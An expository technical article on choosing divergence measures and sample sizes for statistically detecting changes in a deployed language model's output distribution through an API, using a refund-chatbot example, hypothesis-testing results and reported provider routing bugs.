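# Choosing divergence measures for detecting changes in a deployed model's output distribution

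## What does a test for a changed output distribution compare?

Change detection for a deployed model means using statistics to decide, from outputs alone, whether the model behind a service still behaves as it did before. Most people use large language models through an application programming interface (API), which lets them send prompts to a provider's servers and receive text but not inspect the model's weights or the hardware and software that run it. The model also picks its words partly at random, so two different answers to the same prompt don't prove that it has changed. A tester therefore has to compare probability distributions instead of individual texts. A divergence measure, or statistical distance, measures how far apart two distributions are, and a change that looks small on one measure can look large on another.

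### From a prompt to a distribution

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it computes a score z (a logit) for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax formula turns the scores into probabilities for the next token:

P(i) = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Here T is the temperature. Raising it flattens the distribution, and lowering it concentrates probability on the top token. The serving software draws one token from these probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

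An output distribution is defined only for fixed prompts and fixed settings. Suppose a shop's chatbot says whether an order qualifies for a refund, and its first token is "Yes" with probability 0.70, "No" with 0.29 and "Maybe" with 0.01. Halving the temperature changes these probabilities to about 0.853, 0.146 and 0.0002, even though the model is unchanged.

The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed given the tokens before it. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) gives the example of the Llama 3 models, which have a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens. Users often ask for 250 tokens, which makes about 10^1277 possible responses. A tester will almost never see the same long response twice, so counting whole responses won't work. Some tests instead compare only the first token. Others compare features of the text, for example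 with the maximum mean discrepancy, which is a distance between the average feature vectors of two distributions.

### What moves the distribution

Fine-tuning, which is further training on new examples, changes a model's weights. Quantization stores the weights at lower numerical precision, which makes the model cheaper to run and slightly changes its behavior. A new system prompt, the standing instruction that a provider places before the user's text, changes the answers without changing the weights. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) also list the choice of graphics processor, compiler optimizations, and routing errors that send requests to misconfigured servers as causes of change. Providers can also have a financial motive to switch models. *API-TAIL* (2026), a paper on model substitution, considers a provider that answers a fraction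 of its requests with a cheaper model and bills them all at the advertised model's price.

It is hard to establish from outside how often such changes happen. In *Did the Model Change?*, Chen, Cai and colleagues (2021) tested commercial speech, sentiment and facial-emotion services on the same datasets a year apart and found that accuracy had moved by more than one percentage point in 12 of 36 cases. For language models, in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) queried 189 endpoints (each one model at one provider) every hour for more than four months and flagged 37 suspected changes. Such suspicions are hard to confirm. Of the providers they asked about earlier findings, Lambda and Nebius AI would not share details, and xAI and Fireworks AI did not reply.

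Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three bugs that affected its Claude models. The first, a routing error that began on August 5, 2025, sent about 0.8% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers configured for much longer inputs. A routine load-balancing change on August 29 raised that share, which reached 16% in the worst hour, on August 31. By then, two other bugs had appeared. One occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear, so Thai or Chinese characters turned up in answers to English questions. The other, caused by a compiler fault, could exclude the most probable token altogether. The postmortem gives no comparable share of affected requests for these two bugs.

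Users had complained since early August, but Anthropic could not at first distinguish their reports from normal variation in feedback. Its evaluations did not detect the problem either, partly because Claude often recovers well from an isolated mistake. The company deployed the routing fix on September 4, a month after the error began.

A routing error of this kind produces a mixture. If a fraction ρ of requests reaches servers with some other distribution R and the rest still receive P, the service as a whole has the distribution

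Q = (1 − ρ)P + ρR, so that Q − P = ρ(R − P).

The probability of any event can then change by at most ρ, which was 0.008 in early August and 0.16 in the worst hour. These values are averages over all traffic, but Anthropic's routing was "sticky", meaning that a user who had once landed on a wrong server was likely to land there again. A tester with a single account might therefore have drawn nearly every sample from R, or none.

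The result also depends on where the outputs are sampled. In April 2026 Anthropic added a system prompt instruction to Claude Code, its programming tool, that capped the length of answers. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* gives a 3% drop on one evaluation, after weeks of internal testing had shown no loss. The instruction did not affect the API, so a test that sampled the API would correctly have found nothing wrong.

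### Two hypotheses and two errors

Let P be the reference distribution, which the tester recorded or trusted at the start, and Q the served distribution, which the service produces now. The null hypothesis is that P = Q, and the alternative is that P ≠ Q. A test is a rule for deciding from a set of outputs whether to raise an alarm. A Type I error is a false alarm, raised when nothing has changed, and its probability is α. A Type II error is a missed change, and its probability is β. The power of the test is 1 − β, the probability that it detects a change that did occur.

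Suppose the refund chatbot has moved from P = (0.70, 0.29, 0.01) to Q = (0.68, 0.29, 0.03). A tester asks the question ten times, independently, and raises an alarm if "Maybe" appears at all. The false-alarm probability is 1 − 0.99^10, or about 9.6%, and the power is 1 − 0.97^10, or about 26%. Requiring two "Maybe" answers lowers the false-alarm probability to 0.4%, but it also lowers the power to 3.5%. Every test faces this trade-off between false alarms and power. A tester normally fixes the false-alarm probability α in advance, often at 5%, and looks for the rule with the most power at that level.

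Counting "Maybe" ignores the other tokens, but the likelihood ratio uses all of them. It is the probability of the observed outputs under Q divided by their probability under P. Each "Yes" multiplies the ratio by 0.68/0.70, or about 0.971, each "No" leaves it unchanged, and each "Maybe" multiplies it by 3. Six "Yes", three "No" and one "Maybe" give a ratio of about 2.5, which is weak evidence of a change. Seven "Yes" and three "No" give about 0.82, which is even weaker evidence against a change.

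### What the tester knows and what the tester sees

Computing that ratio requires the probabilities under both P and Q, which an outsider seldom has. An engineer who holds an old and a new version of the same system knows both distributions and only has to decide which one produced the outputs. Theory gives the cleanest answers in this case, and no test that uses less information can beat the best test here, since extra information cannot hurt.

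When a model's weights are public, a tester can know P but not Q. The auditor in *API-TAIL* runs the claimed model locally and scores each text the service returns. Statisticians call this identity testing. Knowing P also requires knowing the settings, and honest providers choose their own temperatures, sampling cutoffs, repetition penalties and default system prompts, usually without documenting them. *API-TAIL* therefore tests against a set of legitimate distributions, any of which an honest provider might serve.

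With a closed model, the tester knows neither the old output distribution nor the current one. The tester has a batch of outputs from an earlier date and a batch from today, and tests whether the same distribution could have produced both. This is called closeness testing, or the two-sample problem. Gao and colleagues set up their audit this way even when the reference weights are public, because samples from the reference model are enough. Once a provider replaces a closed model, outsiders can no longer query the old one to collect more outputs.

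Apart from what the tester already knows, a test depends on what the service returns. Under sample access, the service returns only generated text. Under log-probability access, it also returns the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gave to tokens. *Total Variation Distance Estimation in Autoregressive Models* (Price, Tian and colleagues, 2026) formalizes this by letting the tester submit any prefix and receive either one random next token or the log probabilities of the entire vocabulary. With log probabilities, the tester can find the exact probability of an n-token response by making n queries and adding up the log probabilities of its tokens. Doing the same at another service gives the likelihood ratio between the two.

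Commercial services offer less than that. Chauvin and colleagues got log probabilities from 164 (23%) of the 710 endpoints they could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers. These endpoints returned values for only the 5 to 20 most probable tokens, and the values fluctuated between identical requests because the computation is not fully deterministic. Even so, log probabilities help in the refund example. Someone who sees only text must wait for a "Maybe", which appears in 1% of answers under P and 3% under Q. A single reading of its log probability gives about −4.6 under P or −3.5 under Q.

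### Four distances on three tokens

Total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute differences:

TV(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(x) − Q(x)|

Total variation distance ranges from 0 to 1 and equals the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q assign to the same event. For the chatbot, it is ½(0.02 + 0 + 0.02) = 0.02, which is the difference for the event "the answer is Maybe".

The Kullback-Leibler divergence is the average log ratio of the two probabilities, with natural logarithms:

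KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log(P(x)/Q(x))

KL divergence depends on the order of its arguments. Here KL(P‖Q) is about 0.0093 and KL(Q‖P) is about 0.0132. The divergence is infinite if the second distribution gives zero probability to something the first can produce. Suppose Q is instead what remains of P after the provider cuts off rare tokens, so that "Maybe" disappears and its 0.01 is shared between the other two tokens in proportion to their probabilities. The total variation distance is then 0.01 and KL(Q‖P) is about 0.010, but KL(P‖Q) is infinite. Price and colleagues give this as a practical reason to prefer total variation, since a service that keeps the top 20 tokens gives zero probability to some tokens that a service keeping the top 30 can produce.

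The squared Hellinger distance compares square roots of probabilities:

h²(P, Q) = 1 − Σ √(P(x)Q(x)) = ½ Σ (√P(x) − √Q(x))²

In this form it is symmetric and lies between 0 and 1, and the chatbot's value is about 0.0028. *On Choosing and Bounding Probability Metrics* (Gibbs and Su, 2002) and *An Introductory Guide to Fano's Inequality with Applications in Statistical Estimation* (2019) leave out the factor of one half, so their squared distance is twice h².

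Finally, the chi-square divergence divides each squared difference by the reference probability:

χ²(Q‖P) = Σ (Q(x) − P(x))² / P(x)

This gives about 0.041. Gibbs and Su warn that the order of the arguments varies between authors. With Q in the denominator, the value is 0.014.

All four measures are averages of some function of the likelihood ratio r = Q(x)/P(x). For total variation the function is |r − 1|/2 and for chi-square it is (r − 1)², both averaged under P. "Maybe" has r = 3 and "Yes" has r = 0.971, so they deviate from 1 by 2 and 0.029. Squaring turns these deviations into 4 and 0.0008. "Yes" has seventy times the weight of "Maybe" under P, but "Maybe" still contributes far more to chi-square.

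The table splits each distance by token. The raw terms of the Kullback-Leibler divergence can be negative. In KL(P‖Q), "Yes" contributes +0.0203 and "Maybe" contributes −0.0110, which makes "Yes" look like the source of the change. Adding Q(x) − P(x) to each term makes every term non-negative without changing the total, because these differences sum to zero. For KL(Q‖P), the correction is P(x) − Q(x). The last column gives the total for a different change, in which the 0.02 that "Yes" loses goes to "No" and the served distribution becomes (0.68, 0.31, 0.01).

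| Distance | From "Yes" | From "No" | From "Maybe" | Total | Total if "No" gains instead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TV | 0.01000 | 0 | 0.01000 | 0.02000 | 0.02000 |
| KL(P‖Q) | 0.00029 | 0 | 0.00901 | 0.00931 | 0.00095 |
| KL(Q‖P) | 0.00029 | 0 | 0.01296 | 0.01325 | 0.00096 |
| h² | 0.00007 | 0 | 0.00268 | 0.00275 | 0.00024 |
| χ²(Q‖P) | 0.00057 | 0 | 0.04000 | 0.04057 | 0.00195 |

"Yes" and "Maybe" contribute equally to total variation. In every other row, "Maybe" contributes at least 96% of the total, although it makes up at most 3% of answers. Total variation is the same whether the lost 0.02 goes to "No" or to "Maybe". Moving it to "Maybe" instead of "No" makes the Kullback-Leibler divergence 10 or 14 times as large, depending on the direction, h² about 12 times as large, and chi-square 21 times as large. The Anthropic bug that put Thai characters into English answers was this kind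 of change, because it gave probability to tokens that previously had almost none.

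## How much can a single output reveal?

Suppose a tester knows both P and Q and sees one output. A test then amounts to a set A of outputs that raise the alarm. The false-alarm probability is α = P(A), and the probability of a missed change is β = 1 − Q(A), so

α + β = 1 − (Q(A) − P(A)).

To minimize α + β, the tester chooses the set A that maximizes Q(A) − P(A). Each output x in A adds Q(x) − P(x) to that difference, so the best set contains every output with Q(x) > P(x) and none with Q(x) < P(x). Because P and Q both sum to 1, the positive and negative differences are equal in total size. The maximum of Q(A) − P(A) is therefore half the total absolute difference, which is TV(P, Q), and the smallest possible α + β is 1 − TV(P, Q).

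Randomizing the alarm does not help. If a test raises the alarm with probability φ(x) after output x, that output contributes φ(x)(Q(x) − P(x)), which is largest when φ(x) is 1 if Q(x) > P(x) and 0 if Q(x) < P(x).

The likelihood ratio is above 1 when Q(x) > P(x), so the best test is a likelihood ratio test. For the refund chatbot, only "Maybe" has a ratio above 1. Raising the alarm on "Maybe" gives α = 0.01 and β = 0.97, which add up to 0.98, or 1 − 0.02. "No" is equally likely under both distributions, so also raising the alarm on "No" leaves the sum at 0.98, but α rises to 0.30 and β falls to 0.68. Few testers would consider these two tests equally good.

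Carnegie Mellon University's *Lecture Notes 27* present the result as Le Cam's lemma, in a Bayesian form. A fair coin decides whether the output comes from P or Q, and the tester guesses which. The guess is wrong with probability (α + β)/2, so the lowest possible error probability is (1 − TV(P, Q))/2. For the chatbot, this minimum is 0.49, compared with 0.50 for guessing without seeing the output.

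When the tester fixes α in advance, a likelihood ratio test has the most power among all tests with false-alarm probability at most α, by the Neyman-Pearson lemma. The test raises the alarm when Q(x) > γP(x), for some threshold γ, and randomizes when Q(x) = γP(x) if needed to reach α exactly.

The proof compares the likelihood ratio test's alarm probability φ*(x) with any rival test's, φ(x). φ*(x) is 1 where Q(x) > γP(x), so φ(x) cannot be higher there, and 0 where Q(x) < γP(x), so φ(x) cannot be lower. The product (φ*(x) − φ(x))(Q(x) − γP(x)) is therefore never negative. Summing it over all outputs shows that the likelihood ratio test's advantage in power is at least γ times the difference between α and the rival's false-alarm probability. This difference is zero or more because the rival's false-alarm probability is at most α.

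### Running two models side by side

A coupling is a way of drawing two outputs X and Y together so that X has distribution P and Y has distribution Q, with any dependence allowed between them. The smallest probability that X and Y differ, over all couplings, is the total variation distance TV(P, Q). If the distance between the old and new models' output distributions is 0.01, some coupling makes their outputs agree 99% of the time, and no coupling makes them agree more often.

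For the chatbot, the smaller of the two probabilities for each token is 0.68 for "Yes", 0.29 for "No" and 0.01 for "Maybe", which add up to 0.98. With probability 0.98, the coupling draws one token in these proportions and gives it to both chatbots. In the remaining 2% of cases, the old chatbot answers "Yes" and the new one answers "Maybe". Each chatbot then has its correct distribution, and they disagree 2% of the time. No coupling can make them disagree less often, because for any set A the event "Y is in A and X is not" has probability at least Q(A) − P(A), and the largest such difference is the total variation distance.

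Whenever the two outputs agree, a test gives the same result on both. Its power can therefore exceed its false-alarm probability by at most TV(P, Q). By the same argument, if an evaluation scores outputs between 0 and 1, its average can change by at most TV(P, Q). Price and colleagues count this limit on the change in any fixed evaluation metric among the advantages of total variation.

A tester who samples the old and new chatbots separately would see their answers agree only 56% of the time, not 98%. Even two separate answers from the unchanged chatbot agree only 57% of the time (0.70² + 0.29² + 0.01²). Giving both chatbots the same random number may still not produce 98% agreement. If each one uses that number to pick a token by going through its cumulative probabilities in the order "Yes", "No", "Maybe", they disagree 4% of the time, twice the total variation distance.

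The Carnegie Mellon notes also define the Wasserstein distance as the smallest average distance between X and Y over all couplings. If any two different outputs count as 1 apart, this is the total variation distance. With other distances between outputs, it no longer measures how well a test can distinguish the two distributions from a single output. *Bounding Neyman-Pearson Region with f-Divergences* (Mullhaupt and Peng, 2025) gives the example of two normal distributions with the same standard deviation σ. If their means are 2 apart, the Wasserstein distance is 2 whatever σ is, but the total variation distance is about 0.95 when σ is 0.5 and about 0.08 when σ is 10.

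### Equal distance, unequal power

Total variation determines the smallest possible sum of the two errors, but not how they trade off against each other. For example, suppose one service never used to produce a certain token and now produces it 1% of the time. This is a move from Bernoulli(0) to Bernoulli(0.01), where Bernoulli(p) describes an outcome that occurs with probability p. Another service used to answer a question with "Yes" 50% of the time and now does so 51% of the time, a move from Bernoulli(0.5) to Bernoulli(0.51). The total variation distance is 0.01 in both cases, so the smallest sum of errors is 0.99.

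We can plot the false-alarm probability α on the horizontal axis and the smallest achievable β on the vertical axis. A tester who ignores the output and raises alarms at random gets a point on the diagonal from (0, 1) to (1, 0). For the new token, the curve drops vertically from (0, 1) to (0, 0.99), because a single appearance proves the change, and then follows a straight line to (1, 0). For the even split, the curve goes from (0, 1) to (0.5, 0.49) with a slope of −1.02, then to (1, 0) with a slope of −0.98. It stays very close to the diagonal near the left edge.

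These slopes are the negatives of the likelihood ratios, ordered from the largest ratio to the smallest. Mullhaupt and Peng note that flipping the curve upside down gives the best possible ROC curve. An ROC curve plots the detection rate against the false-alarm rate. The table gives the power that each curve allows.

| False-alarm probability | Power, new token (0 to 1%) | Power, even split (50% to 51%) |
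|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00% | 0 |
| 0.1% | 1.10% | 0.10% |
| 1% | 1.99% | 1.02% |
| 5% | 5.95% | 5.10% |
| 50% | 50.5% | 51.0% |

At a false-alarm probability of 0.1%, a test has almost eleven times as much power against the new token as against the even split. The even split is easier to detect only when the tester accepts false alarms more than a third of the time. When the tester can collect more outputs, the two services require very different sample sizes.

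The direction of the change matters too. If the token used to appear 1% of the time and then disappears, the total variation distance is still 0.01. But its absence from one output is weak evidence, since it was absent 99% of the time before. The largest likelihood ratio is 1/0.99, so at a false-alarm probability of 0.1% the power is only 0.101%. *The Sample Complexity of Simple Binary Hypothesis Testing* (Pensia, Jog and Loh, 2024) uses a pair like this to show that swapping the two distributions can make a problem harder when one of them has a much lower prior probability.

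The E-gamma divergence recovers the whole curve. For a number γ ≥ 0, it is

E_γ(Q‖P) = max over A of [Q(A) − γP(A)] = Σ max(Q(x) − γP(x), 0).

Here γ is the weight of a false alarm relative to a detection, and γ = 1 gives the total variation distance. Since Q(A) is the power and P(A) is α, every test satisfies

β ≥ 1 − E_γ(Q‖P) − γα.

For each γ this is a straight line with slope −γ, and no test can fall below it. The likelihood ratio test with threshold γ lies on it. Elkayam and Feder (2016), in *Variational formulas for the power of the binary hypothesis testing problem*, prove that the smallest β at a given α is the largest value of the right-hand side over all γ. Mullhaupt and Peng observe that two pairs of distributions with the same E-gamma values therefore have the same trade-off curve.

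For the new token, E_γ is 0.01 for every γ ≥ 1. For the even split, it is 0.01 at γ = 1, 0.005 at γ = 1.01 and zero from γ = 1.02. For the chatbot, it is 0.02 at γ = 1, 0.01 at γ = 2 and zero from γ = 3.

E-gamma also replaces total variation in the Bayesian problem when the prior odds are uneven. If a change has prior probability a, the least possible error is a(1 − E_γ(Q‖P)) with γ = (1 − a)/a. Suppose one check in a hundred follows a real change, so γ = 99. The chatbot's E_99 is zero, so the least error is 1%, which the tester achieves by never raising the alarm. A single "Maybe" multiplies the odds of a change by only 3, so it would take five in a row (a factor of 243) to make a change more likely than not. For the new token, E_99 is still 0.01, so the least error falls to 0.99%.

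### What a summary loses

Monitoring systems often record a summary of each output, such as a quality score, a label or an embedding (a vector of numbers that represents the text), instead of the output itself. By the data-processing property, replacing outputs with a summary can never raise the total variation distance. Any event defined by the summary, such as "the score is below 3", is also a set of outputs, so the largest difference in probability over summary events cannot exceed the largest difference over all sets of outputs.

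If the scoring is random, we can prove the same result with a coupling that pairs the outputs so that they differ as rarely as possible and gives identical outputs identical scores. The result also holds for E_γ at every γ, so a summary cannot improve the trade-off curve anywhere. The first token of a response is also a summary, so whole responses are at least as far apart in total variation as their first tokens.

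How much a tester loses depends on which outputs the summary merges. Suppose the refund shop records only whether the chatbot said "No". That happens 29% of the time before and after the change, so the distance drops to zero and no number of samples will reveal the change. If the shop records only whether the chatbot said "Yes", the share moves from 70% to 68% and the distance stays at 0.02. But "Maybe" now shares a category with "No", so the largest likelihood ratio falls from 3 to 0.32/0.30, or about 1.07. At a false-alarm probability of 1%, the power falls from 3% to 1.07%, which the total variation distance doesn't show. A summary preserves the whole curve if it merges only outputs with equal likelihood ratios.

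Benchmark accuracy puts all correct answers in one category, no matter how they differ. Price and colleagues call it an indirect proxy because two models can be correct equally often while differing in style or in the number of tokens they use. An embedding that gives every text its own vector loses no information, but the tester loses some later, for instance by keeping only the average vector.

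The shortest useful summary is the verdict of the test, alarm or no alarm. Applying the data-processing property to it turns other divergences into limits on the two errors. Mullhaupt and Peng derive such limits for all divergences that average a convex function of the likelihood ratio, including Kullback-Leibler:

(1 − β) log((1 − β)/α) + β log(β/(1 − α)) ≤ KL(Q‖P).

For the even split, KL(Q‖P) is about 0.0002. At a false-alarm probability of 0.1%, the inequality limits the power to about 0.17%, and the true maximum is 0.102%. Total variation alone gives a looser limit of 1.1%. Using Pinsker's inequality to bound total variation by KL divergence gives the same 1.1%. For the new token, KL(Q‖P) is infinite, so it places no limit on the power.

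A short summary of each output can still work well if the tester knows both distributions and designs the summary for them. Pensia and colleagues show that, up to a constant factor, replacing each output with one of D well-chosen labels multiplies the required number of samples by at most log(n/a)/D, or by 1 if that is larger. Here n is the number of samples needed with full outputs, and a is the prior probability of the less likely distribution. With n = 1,000 and a = 0.01, the logarithm is about 11.5, so using a dozen labels increases the required number of samples by at most a constant factor. Someone watching for an unknown change can't design labels this way because they don't know the new distribution. If a fixed summary gives two outputs the same label, it can't detect a change that only moves probability from one to the other.

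## How many outputs does a test need?

A single output is rarely enough to tell whether a service has changed, so a tester collects many. If the n outputs are independent, we can treat the batch as one large output whose probability is the product of its members' probabilities. Its distribution is P^n before the change and Q^n after it. As with a single output, the best test compares likelihood ratios, and the smallest possible α + β is 1 − TV(P^n, Q^n). The number of outputs a test needs therefore depends on how fast TV(P^n, Q^n) grows with n, which the single-output distance TV(P, Q) does not determine.

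### Two changes with the same total variation distance

The new token (0 to 1%) and the even split (50% to 51%) both have a total variation distance of 0.01 on one output, but their distances differ on two outputs. For the new token, the distance nearly doubles to 1 − 0.99² = 0.0199, which is the probability that the token appears at least once. For the even split, the number of "Yes" answers (0, 1 or 2) has probabilities 0.25, 0.50 and 0.25 before the change and 0.2401, 0.4998 and 0.2601 after it, so the distance increases by only 1%, to 0.0101.

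| Outputs n | TV(P^n, Q^n), new token | TV(P^n, Q^n), even split |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| 10 | 0.096 | 0.025 |
| 100 | 0.634 | 0.080 |
| 299 | 0.950 | 0.137 |
| 10,000 | 1.000 | 0.683 |
| 27,050 | 1.000 | 0.900 |

A single appearance of the new token proves the change, and each output is another chance to see it. With the even split, the only evidence is a slight excess of "Yes" answers. After n outputs the expected excess is 0.01n, but the count has a standard deviation of about 0.5√n, so the ratio of the excess to the standard deviation grows only as √n.

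Suppose the tester wants both errors to be at most 5%. For the new token, the natural rule is to raise the alarm if the token appears at all. This rule never gives a false alarm, and it misses the change with probability 0.99^n, which first drops below 5% at n = 299. Using the 5% false-alarm allowance to also raise the alarm at random on one in twenty batches without the token would lower n to 293, but few testers would want to do this. For a new token with some other small probability ε, the original rule needs about 3/ε outputs, because log 20 is about 3.

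For the even split, the tester counts "Yes" answers and picks a threshold. A normal variable lands more than 1.645 standard deviations above its mean 5% of the time. The threshold must therefore lie that far above the expected count under P and equally far below the expected count under Q. This requires

0.01n = 1.645 × (0.5 + 0.4999) × √n,

which gives n ≈ 27,050, or 90 times as many outputs as the new token needs.

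Kontorovich (2024) showed in *On the tensorization of the variational distance* that if the single-output distance TV(P, Q) is δ, then TV(P^n, Q^n) is at most nδ and at least about 0.18 times √n δ, as long as these are below 1. The two bounds differ by a factor of order √n, and he proved that no bounds based on δ alone can reduce the order of this gap. His proof uses pairs much like the two above. With n = 100, changing the probability from 0 to 1% gives a distance above 0.63, while changing it from 49.5% to 50.5% gives a distance of at most 0.1.

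Knowing both probabilities is enough to predict the growth. Avital, Kontorovich and colleagues (2026), in *Total Variation Distance between Product Distributions*, show that for an event whose probability moves from p to q, the distance between batches is, up to a constant factor, the smallest of

1, n|p − q| and √n |p − q| / √((p + q)(2 − p − q)).

For the new token, the second expression is the smallest up to about n = 50, so the distance at first grows in proportion to n. Beyond that, the third expression is the smallest, and it reaches 1 near n = 200. For the even split, the third expression is the smallest from the start and reaches 1 only at n = 10,000.

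### Distances that accumulate predictably

The Kullback-Leibler divergence is much easier to extend to a batch. The likelihood ratio of a batch is the product of the ratios of its outputs, so its logarithm is a sum of n terms. Each term has the same average, and therefore

KL(P^n‖Q^n) = n KL(P‖Q).

Combined with the limit on the two errors that follows from the data-processing property, this gives a minimum sample size. With both errors at 5%, the left side of that inequality is 0.9 log 19, so n times the divergence must be at least about 2.65. For the even split, KL(Q‖P) is 0.0002, so any test needs at least about 13,250 outputs. The true number is about twice that. For the new token, KL(Q‖P) is infinite and gives no minimum. The reverse divergence, KL(P‖Q), is −log 0.99, or about 0.01005, and its corresponding inequality gives a minimum of 264 outputs, close to the true 293.

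The squared Hellinger distance is never infinite, and it extends to batches almost as simply. Since h² is 1 minus Σ √(P(x)Q(x)), we can look at what happens to that sum. For two outputs x and y,

Σ √(P(x)P(y)Q(x)Q(y)) = (Σ √(P(x)Q(x))) × (Σ √(P(y)Q(y))),

and the same factoring works for any number of outputs. So 1 − h² multiplies:

1 − h²(P^n, Q^n) = (1 − h²(P, Q))^n.

The smallest possible α + β is the sum over all batches of the smaller of P^n and Q^n. The smaller of two probabilities never exceeds the square root of their product, so this minimum is at most (1 − h²)^n, which is at most e^(−nh²). Therefore, log(1/ε)/h² outputs are always enough to get both errors down to ε.

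A tester cannot do much better than this. Avital and colleagues recall the classical bound TV(P^n, Q^n) ≤ √(1 − (1 − h²)^(2n)), which follows from the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality. If both errors are at most ε, the left side is at least 1 − 2ε, and solving for n gives

n ≥ log(1/(4ε(1 − ε))) / (−2 log(1 − h²)).

For small h², −log(1 − h²) is close to h². When the two errors are equal, the upper and lower limits on n are then both roughly a constant times log(1/ε)/h², so n is of that order. At 5% error the upper limit is 3.6 times the lower one, and this ratio falls toward 2 as ε gets smaller.

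| Change | h² | Lower limit at 5% error | Upper limit at 5% error | Outputs needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New token (0 to 1%) | 0.00501 | 166 | 597 | 293 |
| Even split (50% to 51%) | 0.0000500 | 16,605 | 59,906 | about 27,050 |

The two values of h² differ by a factor of 100, and the sample sizes by a factor of 92. A prediction based on total variation would have given the same sample size for both.

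For the refund chatbot, h² is 0.00275 and the limits are 302 and 1,088 outputs. A simple test within these limits is to ask the chatbot 530 times and raise an alarm if "Maybe" appears at least ten times. Both error rates are then about 4.3%. The chatbot needs more outputs than the new-token example, even though its total variation distance is twice as large, because "Maybe" also appeared occasionally before the change.

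The same calculation shows how many more outputs a test needs when it uses a bad summary. Counting only "Maybe" merges "Yes" and "No", which lowers h² by less than 1%. If the shop records only whether the chatbot said "Yes", h² drops to 0.00023, and the test needs about 5,800 outputs. A summary designed for the two distributions increases the number far less. *The Sample Complexity of Distributed Simple Binary Hypothesis Testing under Information Constraints* (Kazemi, Pensia and Jog, 2025) improves an earlier bound on how much using D labels increases the number of outputs needed. It removes the prior probability a from the bound, so log(n/a) becomes log(n). For n = 1,000 and a = 0.01, this lowers the logarithm from 11.5 to 6.9. The paper also covers monitors that each see one output and report one label. Letting each monitor choose its labeling rule after reading the earlier reports reduces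 the number of outputs needed by a factor of about four at most.

All these figures assume that the tester knows P and Q exactly. *On the Sample Complexity of Robust Binary Hypothesis Testing* (2026) starts from Le Cam's result that n is of order 1/h² when α + β must be at most 1/10. It then lets each distribution vary within a set around its nominal value and requires the test to work for every member of both sets. For the new token, suppose each probability could be off by 0.2 percentage points. The hardest change to detect is then from 0.2% to 0.8%, for which h² is only 0.0010. One appearance no longer proves a change, because the token may already have had a 0.2% chance of appearing. Raising the alarm at seven or more appearances in 1,500 outputs keeps both error probabilities below 5%, but requires five times as many outputs as before.

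### Where the Hellinger estimate stops working

A tester may need only weak evidence of a change, for instance to decide which of many services to examine more closely. Statisticians call this weak detection. Suppose the goal is only TV(P^n, Q^n) = 0.1, which means guessing correctly 55% of the time when a change is as likely as not. Detecting the new token then takes 11 outputs, and detecting the even split takes about 158, which is 14 times as many, although their h² values differ by a factor of 100.

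Pensia and colleagues give the possible range. To reach a small distance γ between batches, the required n can lie anywhere from order γ²/h² to order γ/h², and there are pairs of distributions at both ends. Avital and colleagues close the gap with a formula that uses a score for each output,

U(x) = (P(x) − Q(x)) / (P(x) + Q(x)),

which runs from −1 to 1. Under the average of P and Q, the mean of U² is h² up to a constant. Their formula replaces U² by γ|U| whenever |U| is above γ, and n is then of order γ² divided by the new mean. For the new token, U is −1 when the token appears, so the replacement cuts its contribution by a factor of 1/γ. For the even split |U| is about 0.01 everywhere and nothing changes. With γ = 0.1 the formula gives about 19 and 100 outputs, which is right to within a factor of two in both cases.

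### Independent outputs, different prompts and sticky routing

The outputs in a batch can come from different prompts. If they are independent, their KL divergences still add, and their values of 1 − h² still multiply. A prompt on which the old and new models behave alike adds zero to the KL divergence and multiplies 1 − h² by 1. A tester who rotates through ten prompts, only one of which can produce the new token, therefore needs about 2,990 requests to collect 299 useful outputs. Mixing prompts also makes the exact distance between batches hard to compute. Kontorovich cites a proof that the problem is #P-hard, even when each output has only two possible values, so no efficient exact algorithm is known. KL and Hellinger need only one calculation per prompt.

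Dependence between outputs, as in Anthropic's sticky routing, can reduce a test's power more. In the extreme case, an account draws all its outputs from the wrong distribution R with probability ρ and all of them from P otherwise. The batch then has the distribution (1 − ρ)P^n + ρR^n, and its total variation distance from P^n is ρ TV(R^n, P^n), which is at most ρ for every n. At ρ = 0.8%, the share in early August, a tester with one account could not have had power more than 0.8 percentage points above the false-alarm probability, no matter how many outputs the account collected.

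Opening new accounts solves this problem if the service assigns them to servers independently. Each new account has probability ρ of landing on a wrong server, just as each output has a small probability of containing a new token. For a 95% chance that at least one account lands on a wrong server, a tester needs 373 accounts at ρ = 0.008, or 18 at ρ = 0.16, the share in the worst hour. The tester must also collect enough outputs from each account to tell R from P.

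### What asymptotic theory holds fixed

Classical statistics has precise results on how fast the errors fall as n grows without limit. Stein's lemma holds the false-alarm probability α fixed at any level between 0 and 1. The smallest possible β then falls roughly as

e^(−n KL(P‖Q)),

with the null distribution P in first place.

To see why, suppose a test averages log(P(x)/Q(x)) over the batch and passes the batch whenever the average is at least KL(P‖Q) − η, for some small η. If the service hasn't changed, the average converges to KL(P‖Q) as n grows, so the service almost always passes and α drops below any fixed level. Every batch that passes is at least e^(n(KL(P‖Q) − η)) times as probable under P as under Q. The passing batches have a total probability of at most 1 under P, so their total probability under Q, which is β, is at most e^(−n(KL(P‖Q) − η)). The other half of the lemma shows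 that no test achieves a faster rate.

A tester who fixes β instead can make α fall at the rate KL(Q‖P). For the refund chatbot, KL(P‖Q) is 0.0093 and KL(Q‖P) is 0.0132, so every 100 additional outputs multiply β by about 0.39 if α stays fixed, or α by about 0.27 if β stays fixed.

Chernoff information applies when neither error stays fixed and both fall together. The best common rate is

C(P, Q) = −log min Σ P(x)^λ Q(x)^(1−λ),

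where the minimum is over λ between 0 and 1. Swapping P and Q doesn't change it. Setting λ = ½ gives −log(1 − h²), so C is at least that large. It is also at most twice as large, because the negative logarithm is a concave function of λ and is never negative. The new token reaches this maximum, with C = 0.01005. For the even split C is 0.00005, practically the same as h².

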